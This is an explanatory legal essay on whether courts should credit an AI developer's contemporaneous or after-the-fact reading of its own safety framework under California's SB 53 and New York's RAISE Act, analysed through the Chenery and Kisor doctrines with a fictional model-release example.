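# When an AI developer's reading of its own safety framework should count: records made at the time and positions taken in litigation

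## Safety frameworks that bind the companies that write them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A typical framework names the capabilities that would worry the company, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon. It describes the tests staff will run to look for those capabilities and the safeguards the company will put in place if it finds them. The large developers started writing these documents voluntarily, and a company that broke its own framework risked little more than bad publicity. In January 2026, California made the largest developers legally answerable for following their frameworks. New York does the same from January 1, 2027.

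Some passages in a safety framework can be read in more than one way. Whether a company owes a penalty may then depend on its reading of such a passage. The company may have settled on that reading and written it down when it made the disputed decision, or its lawyers may have thought of it a year later. American courts developed two doctrines, the Chenery principle and the limits on deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie*, to handle this problem in disputes with government agencies. It is not obvious how much of either applies to a private company facing a fine.

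### The duty in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a "frontier AI framework" as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from control.

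A "large frontier developer" must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The term covers any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the review of those safeguards before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house.

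SB 53 does not specify what a company must promise under each heading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final votes, noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they handle these risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that a company could therefore lawfully write that it does essentially nothing because it considers the risks unimportant.

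Under this statute, a developer is in breach only when its conduct departs from what it wrote in its framework, so the meaning of the framework's words matters more than it would under ordinary regulation. A factory that misreads its own safety manual still has to meet the government's emission limit. For an AI developer that reads its framework loosely, the statute sets no separate safety standard to meet.

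SB 53's penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Earlier drafts set the cap at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For a developer above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so the total penalty for one bad release is hard to predict.

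Only the Attorney General, not a customer or rival, can sue to recover this penalty. The Attorney General cannot impose it without persuading a court that the developer broke its framework. SB 53 separately bans misleading statements, and its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to that ban, not to the duty to comply with the framework.

The legislature dropped a provision that would have helped with ambiguity. An earlier committee analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, describes annual third-party audits of whether developers comply with their own safety protocols. An auditor can hardly check compliance with a vague sentence without first deciding what it means, so the audits would probably have produced a yearly record of interpretations, most of them made before any lawsuit. The audit requirement was gone by September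 2025, so the first outsider to press a developer on what a passage means may now be someone accusing it of a violation.

### Changing the framework

A developer can change its framework. SB 53 requires it to review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification," to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can use this rule to discard a commitment quickly, even at the expense of public safety. The rule indeed sets no standard for how good the justification must be, but it does require the company to disclose the change and give a reason.

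Reinterpreting the old text carries no such burden. A developer that finds one of its commitments inconvenient can amend it and explain the change, or leave the wording alone and decide that it always meant something milder. SB 53 does not define "material modification," and it leaves open whether a changed reading can be one. The change rule also has no clause that applies new wording to earlier decisions, so a developer accused over something it did in March gets little help from an amendment in June and has a strong reason to argue about what the March text meant.

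### The New York version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the earlier article with one that follows California's closely, often word for word.

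California and New York both require a developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and they have the same rule on material modifications, including the 30-day period. One difference in wording could matter in a dispute over vagueness. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, wording that remains in the codified section (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). A New York enforcer could argue that a framework that is too vague fails this requirement, whatever the developer meant by it. That argument would be harder to make in California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the proper level of detail among the choices California still has to make in carrying out its law.

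| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Core duty | Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework | The same, described "in detail" |
| Material change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
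| Who can sue for the penalty | The Attorney General only | The Attorney General; no private right of action |
| Power to make general implementing rules | None granted | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Before the amendments, the New York penalties were ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York still seems to be preparing to use the law. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

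### No rule on whose reading prevails

Neither statute has a rule on whose reading of an ambiguous framework prevails. SB 53 comes closest by directing courts to construe "this act" liberally to carry out its purposes, but a framework is not part of the act. The amended RAISE Act has no such clause. Both statutes define some terms, but only for their own purposes. New York's new office can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law, and it might try to fill the gap that way. SB 53 authorizes regulations only on federal standards for reporting incidents.

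A court could weigh the developer's and the Attorney General's arguments and decide for itself what the passage means. Or it could defer to one of them, which means accepting that party's reasonable reading even where the court might have preferred a different one. The argument for deferring to the developer is that it chose the words, knows the technology, and was allowed by the statute to choose its own commitments. But a company could then draft loosely and later adopt whichever meaning helped it. Deferring to the Attorney General avoids that problem, but the Attorney General did not write the document and is trying to win the case.

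### An example: 200 customers

A fictional developer, Larkfield, is large enough for SB 53 to cover it. In January it adopts a framework. For any model that crosses a certain threshold of hacking ability, the framework requires two safeguards "before deployment": a filter that blocks requests for help breaking into computer systems, and a team that watches accounts for misuse. The framework does not define "deployment." In March, with neither safeguard running, Larkfield gives such a model to 200 selected customers, who use it in their ordinary work. In June it releases the model to everyone, with both safeguards on.

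Larkfield can argue that the March release was not "deployment" because software companies commonly distinguish a limited preview from a launch, and because it picked these customers and knows who they are. But the safeguards exist because outsiders might misuse the model, and outsiders had access to it in March. One stolen password at one of the 200 firms would have been enough to let in someone Larkfield had not picked.

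SB 53's definition of "deploy" favors the Attorney General without settling the matter. The statute defines the word as letting an outside party use a model, copy it, modify it or build it into other software. It excludes access given for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the model, which does not describe access for customers doing ordinary work. But the definition applies "for purposes of this chapter," and Larkfield's framework is a company document, not part of the statute. The Attorney General would answer that SB 53 requires every framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to "deploy" a model, and that a company writing to meet that requirement presumably used the word in the same sense. That argument is good, but it would be weaker if Larkfield wrote the sentence before SB 53 existed, when its framework was voluntary.

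Larkfield could first state its reading at any of several moments, and it would know different things at each. The March release is its safety decision, which here means a decision to train, use internally or release a model under the framework.

| Moment | Date | What Larkfield knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the framework | January | Not which model will test the words, or which meaning will suit it |
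| Safety decision | March | What waiting for the safeguards would cost |
| Model report, published with the general release | June | That the decision is past and outsiders will read the account of it |
| Public accusation by a former employee | July | What the charge is |
| Subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony | September | That the enforcer is investigating, and what it has asked for |
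| Court brief | The following February | The Attorney General's case, and which reading would defeat it |

A contemporaneous reading is one that Larkfield held and recorded when it made the safety decision in March. A note from January would qualify if the company still held that reading in March. A late reading is one first stated after the decision, even if nobody has complained yet, so an explanation that first appears in the June model report is late. A litigating position is a late reading first stated to defend against an investigation or lawsuit. A reading first stated in a public reply to the former employee's July accusation is a borderline case, because the company may or may not already have had the Attorney General in mind.

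Larkfield had a self-interested reason for its reading at each of these moments. In March it wanted to ship, but it also had to act on its reading, and it could still have waited for the safeguards if it had taken the stricter view. By February its reading could change only the outcome of the case.

Four versions of the story differ only in what Larkfield wrote down, and when:

- **(a)** Two days before the March release, a member of the safety staff writes a dated memo concluding that access for 200 selected customers is not "deployment." The executive who approves the release reads it first. Larkfield's brief makes the same argument.
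- **(b)** Nobody records anything on the point. The argument that this was not "deployment" first appears in the brief.
- **(c)** Nobody records anything before the release. In October, after the subpoena, an employee writes a memo stating that Larkfield had always understood "deployment" to mean general release. The brief cites the memo.
- **(d)** The dated memo from before the release concludes that giving the model to the 200 customers *is* "deployment." The release goes ahead without the safeguards, and the brief argues that it was not "deployment."

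The brief rests on a contemporaneous reading only in (a). The memo there is part of the decision record, the documents made before or at the safety decision that show what the company decided, who decided it and why. The October memo in (c) is not part of that record, though it has a date and an author and may look much the same as an exhibit. In (d), the decision record contradicts the brief.

Version (b) is hard to judge because two different histories fit it. Perhaps everyone in the room in March took "deployment" to mean general release and thought this too obvious to write down. Or perhaps nobody thought about the framework at all, and a lawyer found the argument eleven months later. If Larkfield tells the court that it went ahead because of this reading, the statement is true in the first history but a post hoc rationalization in the second, meaning a reason given afterward that did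 not motivate the decision. A company can sincerely hold a reading it adopted late, and outsiders will find it difficult to tell the two histories apart.

All four versions have the same framework, model, customers and missing safeguards. A judge who asked only what "before deployment" means, and ignored what anyone at Larkfield thought it meant, would have to find a breach in all four or in none. But even that judge might hesitate over (d), because in that version Larkfield's own staff read the words the way the Attorney General does, before anyone there expected a lawsuit.

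## The Chenery principle: a decision is judged on the reasons given when it was made

Federal agencies in the United States grant licenses, approve mergers and impose fines, and people who object to these decisions can usually ask a court to review them. Under the Chenery principle, the court may uphold a decision only for the reasons the agency relied on at the time. The agency's lawyers cannot defend it with a better reason they thought of later. In version (b), Larkfield first makes its argument in a brief eleven months after the release, which looks like the kind of argument this rule excludes. But Larkfield is not an agency, and the rule comes from a case in which it protected businesspeople from the government.

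### The managers' shares

C. T. Chenery and his colleagues managed the Federal Water Service Corporation, a holding company that owned water, gas and electric businesses in thirteen states. They controlled it through a special class of common stock. A 1935 statute required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to decide whether a plan to reorganize such a holding company was fair and whether it would harm investors. The first three plans gave the managers' stock a stake in the reorganized company, and the SEC would not accept that. The fourth, in March 1940, cancelled that class of stock and gave nearly all of the new company to the owners of preferred stock.

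Meanwhile, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares through brokers between November 1937 and June 1940, enough to give them more than 10% of the new company. They paid about $328,000 for stock that would have a book value of about $1.16 million after the reorganization. They openly admitted that they wanted to protect their interests in the company.

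The SEC conceded that the managers had hidden nothing and paid a fair price, but it still refused to let their shares convert into new stock as everyone else's did. The managers had to give up the shares for what they had paid, plus 4% interest. The SEC reasoned that managers are fiduciaries, people who must put others' interests ahead of their own, and that courts had long forbidden fiduciaries to trade in this way. It said it was only applying that case law.

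The case law did not support the order. Courts had never barred directors from buying their company's stock merely because they were directors, and the SEC admitted this when the case reached the Supreme Court. Its lawyers then offered a different defense, arguing that managers control the timing and terms of a reorganization and that the SEC knew from long experience how dangerous it was to let people in that position trade.

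Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, agreed that the 1935 statute gave the SEC power to act on that ground. But the SEC had not done so, and the Court had to judge the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done."

This departed from how appeals normally work. An appeals court affirms a correct judgment even when the trial judge gave a wrong reason for it, because sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter kept that rule and explained the difference by comparing the SEC to a jury. If a result depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and no jury has found it, the appeals court cannot make that finding itself. Congress had likewise given the SEC, not the courts, the job of judging whether this kind of trading harmed investors. The SEC had never made that judgment, so a court that upheld the order on that basis would have made it in the SEC's place.

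Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the SEC's reasoning was already clear enough. He wrote that the Court could make the agency "use more words", but he could not see what they would add.

### The same order, upheld

The case went back to the SEC (a "remand"). The SEC took no new evidence, according to the appeals court's 1946 opinion in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, and in February 1945 it again refused to convert the managers' shares. This time it based its reasoning on the statute. Managers draft the reorganization plan, can amend it at any time, and have special opportunities to learn early what the SEC thinks of it. They also set the dividend and accounting policies that affect the share price. If they are buying stock, they have a motive to keep that price low, and nobody could reliably prove afterward whether they had acted on it. The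 SEC therefore thought it should deny them the profit even if they had behaved honestly.

In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld this second order. It explained that its earlier decision had rejected only the SEC's reason. After the remand the SEC "was bound to deal with the problem afresh," and it could reach the same result if it had proper grounds and stated them clearly enough that a court would not have to guess at them. The managers objected that the SEC was applying a new standard to purchases they had made years before. The Court replied that every ruling on a new question has some retroactive effect, and that the danger of this kind of trading could outweigh the unfairness.

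Justice Robert Jackson, in a scathing dissent, pointed out that the Court was deferring to the SEC's experience on a problem that, by the Court's own account, the SEC had never faced before. Lawson and Postell (2024) also criticize the 1947 decision, partly because only four justices joined the opinion, but do not question the 1943 rule.

The two decisions show that the rule prevents an agency from defending an old decision with a new reason, but not from making the same decision again. Chenery and his colleagues won in 1943 but lost in 1947, after the agency reached the same result for new reasons.

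### Elaborating an old reason and adding a new one

In later cases, courts worked out which explanations come too late. In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), the Interstate Commerce Commission had licensed a new trucking company because a union boycott had disrupted freight service in Nebraska. It did not explain why it had not instead ordered the existing companies to stop refusing freight. Its lawyers told the Supreme Court that such an order would not have worked. The Court answered that the agency had made no such finding, and that judges may not accept "appellate counsel's *post hoc* rationalizations for agency action." The agency had to justify its choice of remedy, as well as its view of the facts, when it made the decision.

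In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a decision made without formal findings. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for an expressway through a park in Memphis, which a statute allowed only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The government defended the decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court found these inadequate and ordered a review based on the record in front of the Secretary when he decided. It also allowed the trial court to question the officials themselves, or the Secretary to prepare formal findings late. The trial court would have to view such findings critically, because they would be partly a post hoc rationalization.

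Two years later, in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Court considered a federal banking regulator's letter refusing to charter a new bank, essentially because the area did not need one. Though brief, the letter gave the reason for the decision. A court that wanted more could ask the regulator to explain that reason more fully, but it could not hold a trial and build its own record.

It can be hard to tell a fuller explanation from a new reason. The Supreme Court's *DACA Decision* (2020), formally *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, treats the difference most carefully. The DACA program protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, and made them eligible to work. In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended it, and the only reason she gave was that it was unlawful. A trial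 judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a better one.

Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, answered with a memo in June 2018 that repeated that the program was unlawful. She added that it was at least legally doubtful, and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as showing that the government would enforce immigration law against everyone.

The Court refused to consider her additions. It counted even legal doubt as a new reason, although doubt sounds like a weaker version of the old one. An official who thinks a program is illegal presumably has to act, whereas one who merely has doubts might leave it alone. Nielsen could have relied on all three reasons if she had made a new decision and followed the procedures for one. Because she wrote instead that she "decline[d] to disturb" the old decision, she could only explain Duke's reason.

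The same test applies to Larkfield's memo in version (a), which concluded that the March release was not "deployment." If the company's brief cited other software firms that use the word the same way, it would be elaborating on the memo. If the brief argued that the model had never crossed the framework's threshold for hacking ability, it would be giving a new reason, because the meaning of "deployment" would then not matter.

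Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed with the Court about Nielsen's memo. He read the cases as barring reasons that lawyers and judges make up on an agency's behalf, not a cabinet secretary's official memo. He also thought it made little sense to ignore Nielsen's explanation and then ask her department for another one. Chief Justice John Roberts answered for the majority that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker." If that is right, a reason given after the decision is no more acceptable from an engineer or an executive than from a lawyer.

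A reason given at the time of a decision may still not be the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce had announced that he would add a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. He gave this reason when he made the decision, so it met Chenery's requirement. But the evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to ask for it. The Court called the reason contrived and sent the decision back. It accepted that an agency may have unstated motives alongside its stated ones, but found that the stated reason in this case did not explain what the Secretary had done.

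### When a court can uphold the decision anyway

A court does not have to send back every decision that contains a mistake. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them, requires courts to consider whether an error was prejudicial. If an agency gave two independent reasons and only one was bad, a court can uphold the decision where it is clear that the agency would have done the same thing on the good reason alone. The court considers whether the error affected the agency's decision, not whether somebody could now defend the result.

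*Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) shows how narrow this exception is. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had barred a Michigan bank executive from the industry and fined him $125,000. An appeals court found that the FDIC had applied the wrong legal test for whether his conduct caused the bank's losses, but still upheld the sanctions because it thought the evidence was strong enough under the right test. The Supreme Court reversed. A remand would have been pointless if the law had required these sanctions, but the FDIC had discretion over whether to impose them and had to decide again under the correct test.

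Some scholars would give courts more discretion. The law professor Nicholas Bagley has proposed that a court first ask whether the agency's error harmed the people challenging the decision. His example is states that sued over an immigration program the government had adopted without the usual public comment period. In his view they had lost nothing, because they learned of the program from press leaks and complained about it publicly. *Against Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law*, a reply in the *Columbia Law Review*, opposes the change.

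It is less clear how far the Chenery principle applies to questions of law. The principle covers judgments that "an administrative agency alone is authorized to make," and deciding what a statute means is normally a court's job. If the law permits only one result, a court can uphold that result whatever argument the agency gave. For forty years, however, under a doctrine called Chevron, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Stack (2007) argued in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that this brought legal interpretation under the Chenery principle too, because choosing among reasonable readings had become part of the agency's job. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. By Stack's logic, the Chenery principle should now apply less to legal interpretation.

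Larkfield's dispute with the Attorney General is also about the meaning of a word, "deployment". If judges decide that meaning for themselves, as they now do with statutes, even a federal agency in Larkfield's position would have a decent argument that it could raise a new point about the word in court.

### Why agencies have to stand by their reasons

Stack begins with the oddity that courts uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave, but do not apply this rule to Congress or trial courts. Congress does not have to give reasons for its statutes, and courts often uphold them on grounds that Congress never mentioned. Appeals courts do the same for trial court judgments. Stack rejects two common explanations for the rule. He argues that it cannot come from the Administrative Procedure Act, because Congress passed the Act three years after the first Chenery decision and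 the Act does not mention the rule. He also argues that judicial review is possible without the rule, since courts review statutes and lower court judgments without it.

Stack's own explanation is that Congress gives away some of its authority to make law when it lets an agency make binding decisions, and the Constitution limits how freely it can do this. One limit, which he thinks courts have largely forgotten, is that the agency must state its grounds for using that authority. The Chenery principle enforces this requirement. It also ensures that officials who answer to the public have adopted the reasons, and that lawyers did not simply write them afterward.

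In the DACA case, the Supreme Court gave more practical reasons for this rule. First, people can respond properly to a decision only if they know the reasons for it at the time. Second, judges and opponents should not have to chase "a moving target." Third, a reason that dates from the decision is less likely to be a convenient litigating position, a concern also behind *Kisor v. Wilkie*. The weight of the first reason is open to question because, as Eidelson notes in the *Yale Law Journal*, courts reviewing agency decisions have not traditionally treated political accountability as their concern.

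Another reason is fair warning. The managers in the 1943 case had broken no existing rule, and Frankfurter wrote that the government must set some standard of conduct before it penalizes otherwise legal transactions. In a letter to Chief Justice Harlan Stone nine days before the decision, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that the case would have been totally different if the SEC had already put its experience into a general rule. He preferred to hint at this in the opinion because the SEC might take a plain statement as an invitation to issue such a rule.

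*Chenery Unmasked*, a law article written eighty years after the first decision, argues that the Court was wrong to make the rule categorical, because relying on a later reason is sometimes sensible. That criticism is stronger outside the setting the rule was made for.

### Whether the rule can bind a private company

The Chenery principle is a rule for courts that review federal agencies, so it does not bind a California court hearing a penalty case against Larkfield. The court could still choose to follow it if the reasons for it applied to this case, but most of them do not.

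Stack's argument depends on delegated power, which a company does not use when it releases its own product. The SEC's order took valuable stock from people who had bought it lawfully, whereas Larkfield's decision to give a model to 200 customers imposed no legal duty on anyone. Larkfield answers to its shareholders and customers, but it holds no public office, and the Constitution does not require it to give reasons for its decisions.

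A penalty action is also a different kind of proceeding. The outcome depends on what the framework required and what the company did, and there is no order for the judge to review. Suppose a driver parks without looking at the sign. If the sign allows parking at that hour, she owes no fine, and she can point this out at the hearing even though she didn't know it when she parked. Larkfield could likewise rely on a reading of "deployment" that its lawyers discovered in February, provided the reading is correct.

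*Calcutt* is a useful comparison because it did involve a penalty. The regulator had imposed the penalty itself, and the Chenery principle limited how the regulator could be defended, but not how the banker could be. In all of the cases above, the rule constrained the government. If a court used it to stop a private defendant from making an argument, it would turn a protection against officials into an advantage for them. The Attorney General, meanwhile, could keep refining the case against Larkfield up to trial.

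The consequences would also be harsher for Larkfield than for an agency. When a court rejects an agency's late reason, it usually sends the decision back, and the agency may well reach the same result, as the SEC did. The delay can matter a great deal. The citizenship question never appeared on the 2020 census because the government ran out of time, and Justice Samuel Alito complained that the courts had blocked the end of DACA for an entire presidential term without holding that the government could not end it. Still, the agency can decide again, while Larkfield cannot redo its March decision. If a judge refused to hear its only argument, the company would lose the case and could owe up to $1 million for a release that its framework may have allowed.

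However, SB 53 lets developers write their own commitments, so when Larkfield decides what "deployment" covers, it is in effect filling in the content of a legal duty, much as the SEC did when it decided what "fair and equitable" meant. The public depends on that choice and has no say in it. SB 53's rule on material modifications also includes a small requirement to give reasons.

This makes the developer's position somewhat like delegated discretion, but the SEC was deciding what other people could do with their property, while a developer writes duties for itself. The legislature also required reasons where it wanted them, and it did not require developers, when they release a model, to record how they read their frameworks. A judge who rejected Larkfield's argument because the company had no March memo would be penalizing it for not keeping a document that no law required. Frankfurter's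 point about fair warning weighs against that, though it would carry less weight if a legislature or regulator announced such a requirement in advance.

In one situation, a court would reach the same result as in Chenery without relying on administrative law. Suppose Larkfield's framework had allowed a release without the two safeguards "if the chief safety officer judges the remaining risk acceptable." If she made no such judgment in March, the company did not meet the condition, and its lawyers cannot meet it for her in February by showing that the risk was low. Frankfurter's comparison with the jury fits this case well, since the framework gives the decision to one person and she never made it. A developer that writes flexible commitments like this needs evidence that someone exercised the judgment. The word "deployment" is different, because whether it covers the March release does not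 depend on anyone at Larkfield having thought about it.

### The 200 customers again

If Larkfield were a federal agency and a court could review its March release, the court would treat the four versions of Larkfield's story differently.

| Version | What the court would probably do | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Memo before the release, same argument in the brief | Judge the release on the memo's reason and let the brief elaborate | *Camp v. Pitts* |
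| (b) No record, argument first made in the brief | Disregard the argument and send the decision back | *Burlington Truck Lines* |
| (c) Memo written after the subpoena | View the memo critically and perhaps question the people involved | *Overton Park* |
| (d) Memo before the release that contradicts the brief | Disregard the brief's argument and send the decision back | *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) |

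Version (a) is safe only because the executive who approved the release had read the memo and, presumably, relied on it. If the memo had stayed in a staff member's drafts, it would show what one employee thought, not why the company went ahead. The census case suggests another problem. Suppose the executive had promised the customers access in February and then asked for a memo permitting it. The memo would have the right date, but it would not be the reason for the release.

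The October memo in (c) is harder to classify. Larkfield would describe it as a fuller account of what everyone had believed in March. Under the DACA decision, however, an agency can elaborate only on a reason it originally gave, and Larkfield recorded none. *Overton Park* is more favorable to Larkfield, because the Court there allowed for late findings in a case that had no earlier ones. The memo would still be suspect even though its author is not a lawyer.

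In a real penalty action against a private company, the Chenery principle would not bar Larkfield's argument in any of the four versions. But Larkfield may also ask the judge to defer to its reading. Stack calls the Chenery principle "the coin with which the agency pays for Chevron deference," meaning that an agency earns deference by making a reasoned choice when it acts. It would be fair to ask the same of a company. In (a), Larkfield can show that a responsible executive adopted the reading before the release, but in (b) it has only its lawyers' word that anyone made a choice.

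## Kisor and the refusal to defer to convenient litigating positions

Courts have long deferred to federal agencies' readings of their own regulations, and Larkfield might ask for the same kind of deference. Like Larkfield, an agency wrote the ambiguous words itself. But courts refuse to defer when an agency seems to have come up with its reading to win the case.

### Asking the author

The practice dates from *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co.* (1945), a dispute over wartime price controls. The Supreme Court wrote that when a regulation's meaning is in doubt, the agency's interpretation is "of controlling weight unless it is plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation." The Court hardly needed this rule to decide the case because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), it had already concluded that the regulation's words clearly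 supported the agency. The doctrine also began with an interpretation that the agency had announced together with the regulation, circulated widely and stuck to.

The reading in the Supreme Court's *Auer v. Robbins* (1997) was much newer. A group of St. Louis police sergeants and a lieutenant wanted overtime pay. Under Labor Department regulations, they could not get it if they were salaried, and they did not count as salaried if their pay was "subject to" reduction for the quality or quantity of their work. The police manual listed 58 offenses, some of which could be punished by docking pay. But the manual covered everyone in the department, and the officers could prove only one case in which a sergeant had lost pay.

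Appeals courts disagreed about whether a theoretical risk of docked pay was enough. The Supreme Court asked the Labor Department, which replied in a brief that there had to be an actual practice of docking pay or a significant likelihood of it. The justices unanimously treated that answer as controlling, and the officers lost. Lawyers have since called deferring to an agency's reading of its own rules Auer deference.

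### The conditions in Kisor

In 1982, James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) denied the claim because its psychiatrist found that he did not have the disorder. After he reopened the claim in 2006, the VA accepted the diagnosis but paid him only from 2006.

Kisor could have received benefits from an earlier date if the VA had overlooked "relevant" service records the first time. He had two new records confirming that he took part in a particular battle. The VA considered them irrelevant because it had turned him down over the diagnosis and had never doubted that he was there. Kisor argued that a record is relevant if it bears on any requirement for benefits. An appeals court found neither position unreasonable, so it deferred to the VA.

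In Kisor, the petitioner asked the Supreme Court to abolish Auer deference. Five justices voted to keep it, though Chief Justice John Roberts did so only out of respect for precedent. But in the majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan collected the limits on the doctrine from earlier cases, tightened some, and told judges to apply them in earnest.

First, the regulation must be genuinely ambiguous. A judge has to work through its text, structure, history and purpose as if there were no agency to consult, and will often find that a confusing sentence has only one reasonable meaning. The justices sent Kisor's case back partly because the appeals court had skipped this analysis. Larkfield might fail this condition, because a judge could decide from the purpose of the safeguards that "deployment" plainly covers the March release.

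Second, if real doubt remains, the agency's reading must be a reasonable interpretation of the words. Some lower courts had treated this as a formality, but Kagan warned that it is "a requirement an agency can fail."

Third, the reading must be the agency's official position. It has to come from people who make policy on the subject, in a kind of document the agency uses for that purpose. The Court had once deferred to staff memoranda because they were official and the government had published them, even though no agency head had approved them. Lower courts had refused to rely on a mid-level official's speech, or on an informal memo about a telephone call between employees. Larkfield's memo in version (a) falls between these examples. A member of the safety staff wrote it and nobody published it, but the executive with authority over the release read it before approving.

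Fourth, the reading must draw on the agency's expertise. Airport security rules limit liquids and gels in carry-on bags, and Kagan asked whether they cover a jar of truffle pâté. The answer depends on why liquids are dangerous, which the security agency knows better than a judge. An agency has no such advantage on an ordinary question of property law. It also gets no deference when its regulation merely paraphrases the statute, because paraphrasing takes no expertise. The same objection would apply to a developer that copied SB 53's definition of "deploy" into its framework and then claimed special insight into what the copied words mean.

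The fifth condition is that the reading must reflect the agency's "fair and considered judgment," a phrase from *Auer*. An agency can fail this condition by taking a position merely to win a case or to defend something it has already done, or by surprising regulated companies.

### Fair and considered judgment

The phrase "convenient litigating position" comes from the Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). In 1981 the Department of Health and Human Services changed a wage calculation that affected Medicare payments to hospitals. A trial court struck down the change because the department had not given the public a chance to comment. In 1984 the department took public comment, reissued the rule, and applied it back to July 1981, so seven hospitals had to return more than $2 million.

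When the hospitals sued, the department pointed to a clause in the Medicare statute that provides for "retroactive corrective adjustments." It had not described the rule as such an adjustment when issuing it, and did so only in the lawsuit. In earlier cases, the department had argued that the clause merely called for a year-end comparison between a hospital's monthly payments and the total it was owed. The Supreme Court refused to defer to what looked like "nothing more than an agency's convenient litigating position."

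The department's reading came late and contradicted its own earlier view, so Bowen most resembles version (d), where Larkfield's memo contradicts its brief. It is less close to (b), where Larkfield recorded nothing either way, because the Court objected to positions "wholly unsupported by regulations, rulings, or administrative practice," and a company with no memo may still have a practice. If Larkfield had given earlier models to selected customers under the same wording and had never treated that as deployment, the reading in its brief would match its earlier practice.

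An agency can receive deference for a reading of its own regulation that it first states while accusing someone of a violation. In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), a Supreme Court case, a Labor Department inspector found that CF&I Steel had given 28 workers respirators that fit too loosely to protect them from carcinogenic fumes. He issued a citation and a $10,000 penalty for failing to set up a proper "respiratory protection program." The commission that hears such disputes, which is independent of the department, threw out the citation because it thought this regulation only required the company to train workers and a different one covered fit. According to the commission, the inspector admitted that he might have cited the wrong regulation.

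CF&I argued that the department's reading was a mere litigating position because it appeared in a penalty case. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Congress had authorized the department to enforce the law by issuing citations, so a reading stated in a citation was part of the agency's action. The litigating positions rejected in earlier cases came from lawyers in a reviewing court, after the agency had finished acting. But the Court noted that a company may get too little notice if it first learns of a reading from a citation, which could count against the reading's reasonableness. It left the lower court to decide whether the department's reading of the respirator rule was reasonable.

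The Supreme Court deferred to the Labor Department's brief in the police overtime case, even though the brief reached it about eight years after the officers sued and the officers objected that it was only a brief. The department was not a party to the lawsuit and had no past decision of its own to defend. It was answering a question from the Court, and the justices saw no reason to doubt that the brief reflected the department's real view. In *Kisor*, Kagan treated this as an exception to the general rule that courts do not defer to readings first offered in briefs. Larkfield could not use the exception, since it would be a party defending its own decision against a fine.

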